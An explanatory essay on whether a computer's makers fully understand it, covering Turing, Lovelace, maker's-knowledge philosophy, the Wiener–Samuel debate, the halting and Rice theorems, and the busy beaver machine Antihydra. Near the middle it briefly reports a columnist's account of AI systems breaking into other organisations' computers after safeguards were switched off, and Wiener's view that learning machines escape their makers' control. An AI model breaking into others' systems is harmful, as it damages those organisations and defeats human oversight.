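# Whether the makers of a computer can fully understand it, and how understanding differs from knowing the design

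## What does it mean to say that a computer is fully understood by its makers?

Engineers choose a computer's parts and decide how to connect them, and programmers write the instructions it runs. Given enough paper, they could list every part, wire, instruction and stored number. Nobody can do that for a thunderstorm or a liver. Many people have therefore concluded that the makers of a computer must understand it completely. The idea goes back at least to the 1840s, before anyone had built a general-purpose computer, and it still appears in newspaper columns about artificial intelligence in 2026. Whether it is true depends on what "understanding" a machine means, because the word covers several different abilities.

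### Programs, specifications and blueprints

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) explains the digital computer by starting from a human computer, a clerk who must calculate by following fixed rules from a book. The machine replaces the clerk with three parts. A store holds numbers, an executive unit carries out single operations on them, and a control takes the instructions in the right order. The store also holds the rule book as a table of instructions, and writing such a table is called programming. In Turing's example instruction, 6809430217, the final 17 specifies addition. The machine adds the number in position 6809 to the one in position 4302 and leaves the result in 4302. Other instructions send the control to a different place in the table if some position contains a zero. These let the machine repeat the same few lines until a condition holds, so a short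 program can produce a very long run.

A present-day computer has the same plan with many more layers. The bottom layer consists of transistors, microscopic switches that a voltage turns on or off. Engineers wire a few transistors into a gate, a circuit whose output is on only when, say, both inputs are on. They build adders and memory cells from gates, and a processor from those. The processor can carry out a fixed set of numerically coded instructions called machine code. Most programmers write source code in a language such as C, which a trained person can read, and another program translates it into machine code.

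More layers lie above the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* illustrates them with a telephone app that blocks call centres. The top layer is the intention to stop calls that annoy customers. Next, a specification states what the system should do: keep a blacklist, update it at set intervals, check each incoming number, and refuse the call if the number is on the list. An algorithm is a procedure that meets the specification, such as a particular way of searching the list. Source code expresses the algorithm, machine code carries out the source code, and at the bottom electricity moves through a chip. Each level allows many versions of the level below it. For example, two programmers can meet the same specification with different algorithms.

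A specification also sets a standard. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Raymond Turner holds that a statement becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If an app doesn't match its specification, the app is wrong and somebody has to fix it, whereas if a description doesn't match the app, the description is wrong. From here on, "blueprint" means a complete and correct description of a machine's parts, connections, program and stored numbers. If a call-blocker has a bug, its blueprint includes the bug but doesn't identify it as an error.

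### Written programs and trained networks

In a hand-written program, a person chose each line, usually for a reason they could explain. A neural network is also a program, but its behaviour depends mainly on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes its input as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and puts the sums through a simple fixed function. It repeats this with the results, layer after layer, until it produces a few numbers that its programmers read as an answer, such as "cat" or "dog".

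Programmers write a training procedure that sets the network's weights, and no person picks them. The procedure starts from more or less arbitrary weights, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a great many examples. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, the neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet the trained network has millions of weights.

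Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are made in the same way on a far larger scale. Anthropic, an AI company, describes its Claude models in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) as trained on large amounts of data rather than programmed directly by people. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that tries to work out from a network's internals what computation it carries out. It states that developers need to design only the training process, and the network learns the capabilities.

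Turing had sketched this arrangement in 1950. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, which would be simpler than writing one for an adult mind. He asked how learning could change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that the basic rules never change, and that learning alters only lesser ones "claiming only an ephemeral validity". In a neural network, training changes the weights but not the code that multiplies and adds. After training, the weights normally stay fixed too, and the makers can read every one of them. They therefore have as complete a description of a trained network as of any payroll program, although nobody chose most of what the network contains.

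### The argument, step by step

With these terms the argument for complete understanding comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. People made the machine.
2. Its design is complete: a blueprint of it exists, and the makers have it.
3. Everything the machine does follows from the blueprint together with the input.
4. Whoever has a blueprint from which all of a machine's behaviour follows understands the machine completely.
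5. So the makers understand the machine completely.

Premise 1 is where computers differ from natural things. The makers of a computer have its design drawings from the start, while a physiologist has to discover the structure of a liver and may get it wrong.

The best illustration of premise 3 is a toy machine that Turing described. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second, so it has three positions. A lever can hold the wheel still, and a lamp lights in only one position. A small table can describe the whole machine.

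| Position now | Next position, lever off | Next position, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | dark |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | dark |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | lit |

Given the starting position and what happens to the lever, the table determines everything that follows. Turing compared this with the French mathematician Laplace's view that someone with a complete description of the universe at one moment could predict every later moment. He thought predicting a computer was closer to being practical. In the universe, he wrote, the displacement of a single electron might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A machine that jumps between a limited number of well-separated states does not magnify small errors in that way. Some computers include a random element, an electronic equivalent of throwing dice, and to predict those one has to count the throws as part of the input.

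Turing also gave an example that shows how much knowing a program's design helps in predicting what it will do. He set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. But someone who has the instruction table can work out the reply by following the instructions.

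The first three premises are about the machine and the papers that describe it. Premise 4 moves from what a person has to what she understands, so its meaning depends on what "understands" means.

### Five things that "fully understood" can mean

Suppose Turing's wheel is a timer, specified to light the lamp for one second in every three. Someone who fully understands it might be able to do any of the following.

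1. She can look up any part. If someone asks about the lamp at position 2, she finds the entry: dark.
2. She can trace any single step. With the wheel at position 2 and the lever off, the next click brings it to position 3 and the lamp lights.
3. She can predict any output. If the wheel starts at position 1 and nobody touches the lever, then after 100 seconds it has made 33 full turns and one further click, so it stands at position 2 and the lamp is dark.
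4. She can explain why the outputs are right. The lamp lights for one second in three because three clicks make a full turn and exactly one of the three positions lights it.
5. She can say what would change if someone altered a part. With a wheel that clicked through a quarter of a turn there would be four positions, and the lamp would light for one second in four.

One person can do all five in a minute on a machine this small, so the differences between them hardly seem to matter. They matter on larger machines because writers use the same word for different items on the list. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the makers of a trained network have all its weights and elementary operations and can compute anything they like about its inner workings. That is looking up and tracing, and Lillicrap and Kording grant that it amounts in a sense to "a complete description". But they say that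 neither they nor anyone they know can tell how the network sorts cats from dogs, so what they find missing is an explanation. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it more precisely or designing it better. Their definition covers prediction and, roughly, alteration, so an engineer could meet it without ever saying why an answer was correct.

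Turing described another standard. When programmers of his day used a machine for ordinary calculations, they wanted "a clear mental picture" of what it was doing at every point of a run. This meant tracing every step in their heads, which Turing said they could do only with a struggle.

A blueprint is enough for looking up, tracing, predicting and altering, at least for someone with unlimited patience. Explaining why an output is right also requires the specification, which defines what counts as right, and an account of how the design ensures that the specification is met. Noughts and crosses offers a simple example of such an account. Lillicrap and Kording count 255,168 possible games, yet three rules, applied in order of importance, are enough to play without ever losing. A person with a printed list of the correct reply to every position could predict each move of a perfect player. The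 three rules are much shorter than the list, and someone who knows them could use them to show a beginner why the player never loses. Philosophers have several accounts of what exactly she has that the owner of the list lacks.

### Which makers, and with how much time

"The makers" may be one person or a thousand. Turing estimated that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and that a program large enough to hold a convincing conversation would therefore take about sixty people fifty years. Each of them might know their own part thoroughly. Saying that the makers understand the program could mean that at least one of them understands all of it, or only that each part has at least one maker who understands it. Premise 2 is true on either reading, because a firm can own a blueprint that no employee has read in full.

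The makers of a machine are also only a small part of the people it affects. The essay *Physicality and Comprehensibility* compares two devices that keep an engine at a steady speed. In the older one, a centrifugal governor, weights swing outward as the engine speeds up and throttle it, and a curious child can watch this happen. The software version reads a speed sensor, averages the last few samples, decides how fast to move a fuel valve, and applies a further rule to stop the speed from oscillating around the setting. Its programmers may understand it in detail, but the public and the legislators who might want to regulate it probably do not.

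Whether the makers can predict a computer's behaviour also depends on how much time they have. Something is possible in principle if a person could do it with unlimited time and care, and possible in practice if actual people can do it in the time they have. Turing's wheel has three states, so a table of its behaviour is easy to write down. He put the number of states of the Manchester computer at about 2 to the power 165,000, a number with some fifty thousand digits. A table like the wheel's exists for that computer as a mathematical object, but nobody could ever write it down. The blueprint is much shorter, and a clerk with enough time could use it to follow any particular run one instruction at a time. The claim that "the makers can predict whatever it will do" could therefore mean that the clerk could work out the answer given unlimited time, or that an engineer could work it out in an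 afternoon.

### What people conclude from the argument

The oldest conclusion is that a computer cannot surprise the people who programmed it. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform," a line Turing later quoted. Turing also considered a later variant, that a machine can "never take us by surprise," as an objection to thinking machines, and rejected it. In 1960, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel defended a view similar to Lovelace's against the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

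Other writers conclude that computers stay under control. The investor Marc Andreessen called AI "a computer program like any other" in *Why AI Will Save the World*, and AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him as adding that it is "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". The columnist Michael Hiltzik made a similar argument in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) about a series of incidents in which AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. He wrote that the systems were still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers had encouraged them or stopped paying attention. In one case, he wrote, OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that would have prevented the break-in.

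In *There is no rogue AI, only rogue program directors*, newspaper reader Julie May (2026) argued that because executives direct the programming, they are answerable for what comes out. In the mid-1950s she had worked for an astronomer whose group used an early mainframe, and the watchword then was "garbage in, garbage out". None of these writers spells out how understanding fits into the argument. May hardly needs to, since people can be answerable for something they do not understand. The claim about control depends more on understanding, at least where control means foreseeing what a system will do and preventing it.

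The remaining conclusion is that, because people designed the computer to obey simple commands, it obeys them without any idea of what is happening. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described this as the common opinion in *Why People Think Computers Can’t* (1982), and went on to attack it. Turing had suggested a reason for this attitude in 1948, when he remarked that we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in a thing whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

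A similar view appeared in September 2026 in an essay by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Battelle (2026), in *On Suleyman’s Conjecture*, quotes its opening, which calls AIs "internally hollow, designed to follow instructions". Suleyman was writing about consciousness and feeling, which are not the same as understanding, and he had a commercial interest in the matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026) notes that his target, Anthropic, is both a competitor of Microsoft and a supplier that Microsoft pays a great deal of money. However, he did not draw the conclusion about control. The same column quotes him as calling the control of something more capable than all of humanity "already an immense challenge".

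## Must people understand what they make?

The first premise of the argument for complete understanding is that people made the machine. For several centuries, philosophers held that a maker knows her product in a way nobody else can, a view historians now call the maker's knowledge tradition. If this view is right, making a computer is enough to understand it, and the blueprint only records what the makers already knew.

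### The clockmaker and the onlooker

The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides, in the *Guide for the Perplexed* (1904 translation), compared what a craftsman knows about a water clock he built with what an onlooker knows about it. In the clock, running water moves weights, draws threads and lets little balls drop to mark the hours. The craftsman had these movements in mind first and built the clock to match, so he did not learn them by watching. The onlooker learns something from each movement he sees and may eventually understand the whole mechanism. But he cannot know a movement before it happens, and if the clock had infinitely many movements he would never finish. Maimonides thought that God knows the world as the craftsman knows the clock, while people know it as the onlooker does.

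Maimonides assumes that the thing is made in accordance with its maker's knowledge, and a human clockmaker meets this condition only in part. He chose the size of the hole the water runs through, but he did not make water, and he knows how fast it runs because somebody once measured it. If the measurement was wrong, the clock runs slow, and he finds out the same way the onlooker does. The onlooker is also better placed than Maimonides allows, since he could open the case and work out the next movement from the mechanism.

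In *Six Lessons to the Professors of the Mathematics*, Hobbes (1656) used the idea to separate the sciences. He argued that we can prove things about a subject from their causes only if we construct the subject ourselves. Geometry qualifies because we draw the lines and figures, and political philosophy because we make the state. Physics does not, since we find natural bodies ready-made and have to guess from their effects what might have produced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes' Philosophy of Science* explains his reasoning with billiard balls. Someone who watches one ball strike another sees the first move and then the second, but could not see the one causing the other even with a microscope. Hobbes thought that makers learn the causes by attending to what they do as they construct a thing, and that everyone else can know only possible causes.

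Hobbes wanted geometrical definitions to include the motions that produce a figure, and he complained that Euclid's first definitions left them out. For example, someone can draw a circle by tying a string to a peg, pulling it tight, and walking round the peg with a stick at the other end, scratching a line in the ground. That person knows that every point on the circle is equally far from the centre because the string stayed the same length.

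But a circle has other properties, and Hobbes's own mistakes about them count against his view. He tried many times to find a straight line exactly as long as a given arc. In another piece in the same volume of his works, he argued that the square on a quarter of the circumference equals ten squares on half the radius. For a circle of radius r this means that (πr/2)² = 10(r/2)², so π would have to be the square root of 10, about 3.162. Archimedes had shown some nineteen centuries earlier that π is less than 3 1/7, which is about 3.143. Hobbes knew exactly how to make a circle, but he was still wrong about the length of its circumference, which that method determines.

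The Neapolitan scholar Giambattista Vico made the idea into a general principle in 1710. He wrote that the true (*verum*) and the made (*factum*) are interchangeable. As Daboin explains in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, "true" means something like "intelligible to its maker", and Vico defined science as knowledge of how a thing comes to be. In his view, God understands everything because he made everything, and human truth compares with divine truth as a flat painting does with a solid sculpture. People best understand things they made themselves, such as the objects of arithmetic, which they made by abstracting the idea of a unit. In physics, they understand most where an experiment lets them produce something similar to what happens in nature.

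Vico also answered Descartes, who had built his philosophy on the certainty that he was thinking and therefore existed. Vico agreed that thinking is a sure sign that I exist, but he argued that it gives me no science of my own being because it does not cause me to exist. On this view, a person can be entirely certain of a fact without understanding it at all.

In his later *New Science*, Vico extended the principle to history, arguing that people can understand the world of laws, languages and customs because people made it. Esposito's *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* lists artefacts and codes among the things that, for Vico, we really know. But a large group of people can make something that most of them cannot explain. English speakers made English over many centuries, mostly without planning to, and most of them could not write down its grammar.

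Esposito began studying the subject after reading about the first synthetic bacterial cell. Its makers had coded into its genes a sentence from the physicist Richard Feynman's blackboard, "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." This means only that building something is necessary for understanding it, whereas the argument about computers depends on the converse, that building something is sufficient for understanding it. Vico's principle would imply both claims, but Hobbes's trouble with the circle counts against the second.

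Plato doubted that the maker was the best judge of his own work. In the tenth book of the *Republic*, Socrates argues that only the horseman knows what a horse's bit and reins should be like, because he uses them. The smith and the leatherworker who make them do not know, and neither does a painter who paints them. In the same way, a flute player tells the flute maker which flutes play well, and the maker, who has only correct belief where the player has knowledge, takes his word for it. Plato's reason was that a tool's quality depends on the use it exists for.

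Plato's user is the authority on what a thing should do. The flute maker knows how wide he bored the holes, which the player may not know. Similarly, a payroll clerk may know that a program miscalculates overtime on public holidays without being able to read its code, while the programmer who wrote it thinks it works. Plato and Hobbes can therefore both be partly right. But explaining why a machine's outputs are correct requires both the user's knowledge and the maker's, and making the machine guarantees at most the maker's.

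### What a maker knows without looking

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses a simple example to examine what is special about a maker's knowledge. In *What a maker's knowledge could be* (2016), he imagines a chess game in which Alice moves her king's pawn forward two squares. Her opponent, Bob, sees the move and reports it to Carol in the next room. All three now have the same information, so if Alice knows the move in a special way, Floridi argues that the difference lies in the account she can give of it. Bob can say that he saw the pawn move. Carol can say only that she received a message, which in Floridi's strict terms does not amount to knowledge. Alice can say that she moved the pawn herself, as part of an opening she had planned. She could say this even if she were playing by post and could not see Bob's board.

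In Floridi's other example, Alice puts two spoons of sugar in a cup of coffee while Bob is out of the kitchen. Bob has to taste the coffee or ask to find out whether it is sweet, but Alice already knows. Philosophers traditionally divide knowledge into what we can work out by reasoning alone and what we learn from observation. Alice's knowledge fits neither description, because she had to act in the world but didn't do so to find anything out. Floridi calls this knowledge *ab anteriori*, meaning that she knows a fact that could have been otherwise, and knows it because she made it true.

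He assumes that Alice succeeds because he wants to know what her knowledge consists in when she has it. In practice, she might have picked up the salt by mistake. She would then have been confident about the coffee without knowing anything about it, and Bob would have been the first to discover the mistake. Programmers often make this kind of mistake. Suppose a programmer means to charge postage on orders below £50 but types a comparison sign that also catches orders of exactly £50. If a colleague asks what the program does, she will describe what she intended, although the program contains a different sign. To learn what she wrote, she has to read her own program, much as Bob looks at the board.

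Even when a maker succeeds, making the thing gives her knowledge only of what was in her plan. Alice knows that the coffee has sugar in it because she put it there, but doing so taught her nothing about how sugar dissolves. When she moves a pawn two squares, she knows where it is and knows all the rules of chess, but she does not know whether she has just started to lose. Of the five abilities that "fully understood" can cover, making something successfully lets a person look up the parts she put in without inspecting the result. It also gives her part of an explanation, because she remembers what each part was for. She must still work out any predictions.

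Floridi's example also has a consequence for the argument about computers that he does not draw. If maker and observer hold the same information, then a stranger who reads a correct blueprint has every fact about the machine's construction that the designer has. The designer also knows her reasons, such as why she put a valve in one place rather than another. If she forgets them and nobody wrote them down, she knows no more about the machine than the stranger does.

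### Designing, assembling, breeding and training

Makers differ widely in how much of the product they planned. A designer chooses the parts and how to arrange them, normally with a purpose for each. If the builders follow her drawings, she knows the arrangement without inspecting it. This is the case that the maker's knowledge tradition describes best, and people who say that we must understand computers because we made them usually have it in mind.

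People can assemble something, however, without understanding it. One of Floridi's examples of making is building an Ikea table. The builder knows that a certain bolt is in a certain hole because he put it there, but he may not know what the crossbar is for until he leaves it out and the table wobbles. Similarly, a worker who fits processors into circuit boards makes computers in an ordinary sense of the word, and nobody expects her to explain how they work.

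A breeder controls even less. To get faster greyhounds, she mates fast dogs with each other for many generations. She knows each puppy's parents without examining it, because she arranged the mating. But she did not choose the shape of its heart or the make-up of its muscles. Even if the breed is entirely her work, she has to study the dog to learn why it is fast, just as a vet would.

Turing thought that teaching a machine would have something in common with this. In his proposal for a child machine, he compared the machine's structure to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Someone who trains a machine knows the training procedure as a designer does, but she didn't plan the numbers it produces. For those she is in Bob's position and has to read them off the machine, even though she made it. This applies equally to the weights in a modern neural network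 and to the numbers in the much simpler learning programs of the 1950s.

The premise that people made the machine can mean that somebody chose each part for a reason, or that somebody chose a procedure and waited to see what it produced.

### Lovelace, Turing and surprise

The dispute about computers goes back to 1843, when Ada Lovelace published notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine. She warned readers not to expect too much of it. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but could do whatever we knew how to order it to perform. She saw its role as helping us make available what we already know. She did expect people to learn something from programming it, because arranging formulas for the engine would show the mathematics in a new light.

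Lovelace set a limit on the machine, and the knowledge she mentioned is knowledge of how to give the order. She did not say that programmers know in advance what their machines will do, though people often quote her as if she had. The same note contains a program for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that is laborious to work out by hand. She knew how to order that calculation, but if she had also known all the results, there would have been no point in building the engine.

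One variant of Lovelace's remark is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Turing granted that this assumption is often useful, but it is false, and people who make it see no value in working out consequences. For example, anyone who can multiply knows enough to work out whether 8,633 is prime, but hardly anyone could say at once that it is 89 times 97.

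Turing's reply to Lovelace directly answers the idea that making something gives the maker complete knowledge of it. A programmer can read her program without knowing its outputs, even though they follow from it. Turing had proved in 1936 that for some questions about programs, no general method can always find the answer, but his reply doesn't depend on that result. It requires only that working out consequences takes time and that people make mistakes.

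Later in the paper he went further, writing that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, although the teacher may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. A programmer who is surprised by a machine could have predicted the result if she had taken more care. The teacher, like a parent with a child, can make fair predictions without knowing what is happening inside.

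The legal philosopher Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Lovelace was writing about originating something, not about surprise. Originating something is neither necessary nor sufficient for surprising anyone. A rainbow can surprise me without having originated anything, and I may not be surprised at all if a gifted friend proves a new theorem. Delacroix also separates trivial surprises, which come from our limited ability to store and process data, from those that make us rethink something. The surprises Turing got from his hurried calculations are of the trivial kind.

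She applies this to AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016. Its famous move 37 was one of an enormous number of legal moves, but no expert had foreseen its value, and it made experts reconsider how the game should be played. Delacroix argues that the experts, not the program, originated something when they saw that the move called their assumptions into question. To originate something, she argues, one has to interpret what an audience expects and challenge it in a way that the audience can still follow. Turing took nearly the opposite view in a 1951 broadcast, which she quotes. He was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if a program led it to do something interesting that we had not anticipated.

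Delacroix reads Lovelace better than Turing does, since the word "surprise" does not occur in Lovelace's notes. But Lovelace was asking what the machine can do, and the question here is what its makers know. For this question, the surprises that Delacroix calls trivial are the important ones. If a program surprises its programmer because she had no time to do the calculation, she did not know what it would do, whether or not anyone would call the result original. So Turing may have been right that programs can surprise their programmers, even if he misread Lovelace.

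### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Ten years later, two people who knew the machines well argued about this in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He wrote that this was often taken to mean that people must always be able to interfere with a machine they have made. He thought the whole attitude should be rejected.

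Wiener conceded that, in principle, we may well be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine we make "sooner or later". He objected to what people inferred from this, because comprehending the machine might take as long as the machine's own run, or longer, or generations. Suppose that a machine carries out a million steps a second and runs for one minute. A clerk who checked one step a second without sleeping would need almost two years to follow it. If the machine was doing something harmful in that minute, she would understand it fully, but too late to prevent the harm. Wiener compared this with a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react, and with the owner of an automatic bottle factory who goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

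His main example was checkers, or draughts. A simple program scores each possible move on several factors, such as pieces won or lost and how freely the remaining pieces can move. It multiplies each factor by a weight, adds up the results, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to work out from the record of past games which weights would have best fitted the wins, then continues playing with those weights.

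Learning can change which move the machine plays. Suppose that move A wins one piece but loses two points of mobility, while move B wins nothing and gains two points of mobility. If a piece counts for 5 and a point of mobility for 1, A scores 3 and B scores 2, so the machine plays A. If learning lowers the value of a piece to 3, A scores 1 and B still scores 2, so the machine plays B. The programmer chose the factors and the method of adjustment, but she did not choose the new value of a piece.

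Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, programs that learn to play games could clearly outplay the person who programmed them. He concluded that they escape the "completely effective control" of their maker and show originality in their tactics and even in the weights they settle on. More generally, he wrote, this way of programming leaves the designer without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

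Wiener's own article shows that he understood something about the checkers programs even though he could not foresee their moves or beat them. The programs were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, and he explained that this was because they kept the same strategy throughout the game. On a nearly empty board, the value of pieces matters less and the problem is to manoeuvre into position. He suggested a separate search for the best policy once few pieces were left.

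Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied that September. According to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, the program had begun to beat him early on, so he knew Wiener's example better than Wiener did. In an excerpt from the reply in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer set. Anyone who thinks otherwise, according to Samuel, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

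Whether the two men disagree depends on what "put in" means. If Samuel meant that everything a machine does follows from its program and the data it receives, then checkers is no counterexample, because each new weight followed from the starting program and the record of games. Wiener's account of how the machines learn implies the same, as does his "sooner or later". If Samuel meant that whatever comes out was already in the programmer's head, he was wrong, as his own lost games showed. His mention of subsidiary intentions, derived by rule, suggests the first, weaker claim, since those intentions still have to be derived, and the machine does this faster than the programmer can.

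On that reading, Samuel could accept Wiener's point about time without changing his own position. Wiener's bottle factory example doesn't require machines to have a will either, since the machinery causes the damage by doing exactly what the owner ordered. Samuel's denial that machines have a will is a stronger objection to Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, because the slaves had purposes of their own and a checkers program does not obviously have any.

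Wiener and Samuel disagreed about originality, which Wiener said learning machines unquestionably show and Samuel traced back to the programmer. They disagreed partly about what the word means, as Turing and Delacroix do. Their other disagreement matters more for makers. Wiener denied that people can always step in and correct a machine merely because they built it. Samuel's principle gives no reason to think they can, because it concerns where a machine's behaviour comes from, and stepping in requires somebody to know what the machine is doing while there is still time to stop it.

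Samuel returned to Wiener's views two decades later, after Wiener's death. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper in which Wiener still saw no great harm in computers and described their dangers as those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". That is close to what Samuel argued in 1960. In 1981 he called Wiener's later worries almost paranoid and thought events had shown them to be largely unjustified. He was judging harm, and did not return to the question of how well programmers could follow their machines. He also listed what Wiener could not have foreseen in 1952, including a great increase in speed and complexity and the prospect of a million circuit elements on a square centimetre of chip. By Wiener's reasoning about time, each of these makes it harder for the makers to keep up.

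## How much of a machine's behaviour can be worked out from its design?

A program's maker can have its full text and unlimited time and still have no method that is sure to answer some questions about it. The best-known of these is whether the program ever stops. Wiener granted in 1960 that people could eventually understand any machine they make, but worried that they might do so too late. Questions like this one are exceptions to what he granted, because more time does not guarantee an answer.

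### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts up from 1 until it reaches 100 will eventually stop, but one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number never will. Nobody can write a checking program that, given the text of any program and its input, always reports correctly whether that program will stop. The proof is a modern version of an argument that Turing published in 1936.

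1. Suppose that somebody has written HALTS, and that it always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Use it to write another program, CONTRARY. This takes the text of a program *p* and runs HALTS to find out whether *p* would stop if its input were its own text. (There is nothing odd about such an input. A program that counts words can count the words in its own code.)
3. If HALTS answers "stops", CONTRARY goes into an endless loop. If HALTS answers "runs for ever", CONTRARY stops at once.
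4. Now run CONTRARY on its own text. If it stops, HALTS must have answered "runs for ever". If it runs for ever, HALTS must have answered "stops".
5. HALTS was wrong in both cases, which contradicts step 1. So HALTS cannot exist.

HALTS is given the entire program and its input, so missing information is not the problem. The theorem rules out any single method for determining whether every program halts. It does not identify a particular program for which nobody can ever know the answer, and for many programs, such as the two counting programs, the answer is obvious.

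Even a patient person with a machine's complete design cannot always predict what it will do. Someone who follows a program step by step will eventually see it stop, if it ever does. But if it never stops, she cannot find that out by following it, because at every point it might still be about to finish. She needs a proof that it never stops, and no method is certain to find one.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. One example is calculating every employee's pay correctly. Rice proved that, for any such property, no method can decide for every program whether the program has it.

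The proof turns a checker for the property into HALTS. Suppose somebody had a program, PAYCHECK, that could tell whether any program calculates pay correctly. To find out whether some unrelated program *p* stops, she could take a correct payroll program and write a new program that first runs *p*, discards the result, and then does the payroll. If *p* stops, the new program pays everyone correctly, though later. If *p* never stops, the new program never reaches the payroll. PAYCHECK's answer about the new program would therefore show whether *p* stops, for any *p*. The same method works for other properties, but if a program that never produces any output has the property, she uses the opposite property instead.

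Rice's theorem usually covers the question of whether a program meets its specification. It does not apply to facts about the program's text, such as its length, or to what happens in its first hundred steps. A maker can always look up a part or trace a step.

### A small machine that nobody has mastered

A program's behaviour can be hard to work out even if the program is neither huge nor contrived like CONTRARY. A game invented by the mathematician Tibor Radó in 1962 shows this. It uses Turing machines, the simple imaginary computers of Turing's 1936 paper. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a few states. Each of its rules applies to one combination of state and symbol, and specifies what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. The machine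 stops if it reaches a combination that has no rule.

When started on a tape of zeros, some machines with *n* states eventually stop and others run for ever. The busy beaver value S(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any that stop. A method for calculating S(*n*) for every *n* would also show whether any such machine stops, because a machine still running after S(*n*) steps will never stop. No general method can determine that for every machine, so none can calculate S(*n*) for every *n*, but people can try to find particular values.

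The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth, predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth. An online group, most of them without academic posts, proved it in spring 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the value as 47,176,870. The proof goes through 181,385,789 machines and runs in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The group wrote deciders, programs that recognise certain kinds of endless behaviour and answer "unknown" for the rest. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed proofs of their own. One of the thirteen enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found the loop just by running the machine.

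With six states, the group met a machine that they could not decide at all. They call it Antihydra, and its complete rule table fits on one line:

`1RB1RA_0LC1LE_1LD1LC_1LA0LB_1LF1RE_---0RA`

Each block between underscores gives the rules for one of the states A to F, first for reading 0 and then for reading 1. The opening "1RB" means that when the machine reads 0 in state A, it writes 1, moves right and goes to state B. The dashes mark the missing rule, where the machine would stop.

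BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* explains what these rules compute. The calculation starts with the number 8 and a counter at zero. If the number is even, the counter goes up by 2, and if it is odd, the counter goes down by 1. The number then increases by half of itself, rounded down, and the process repeats. The numbers run 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, and the counter goes to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11. Antihydra stops if the counter ever reaches −1, which requires more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

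Nobody expects the counter to reach −1. Contributors have followed the rules for 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, by which point the counter had passed 2^37. Suppose that odd and even numbers come up like heads and tails, and let *q* be the chance that the counter ever gets to one below its present value. Half the time this happens at once. Otherwise the counter goes up by 2 and then has to come down by 3, which has a chance of *q*³. So *q* = ½ + ½*q*³, and since the counter tends to rise, the solution that applies is about 0.618. To reach −1, the counter would now have to fall by one over 2^37 times, each with chance *q*, so on this assumption the overall chance is less than 1 in 10 to the power 28 billion. The mathematician John Conway called such conclusions "probvious", a blend of "probable" and "obvious".

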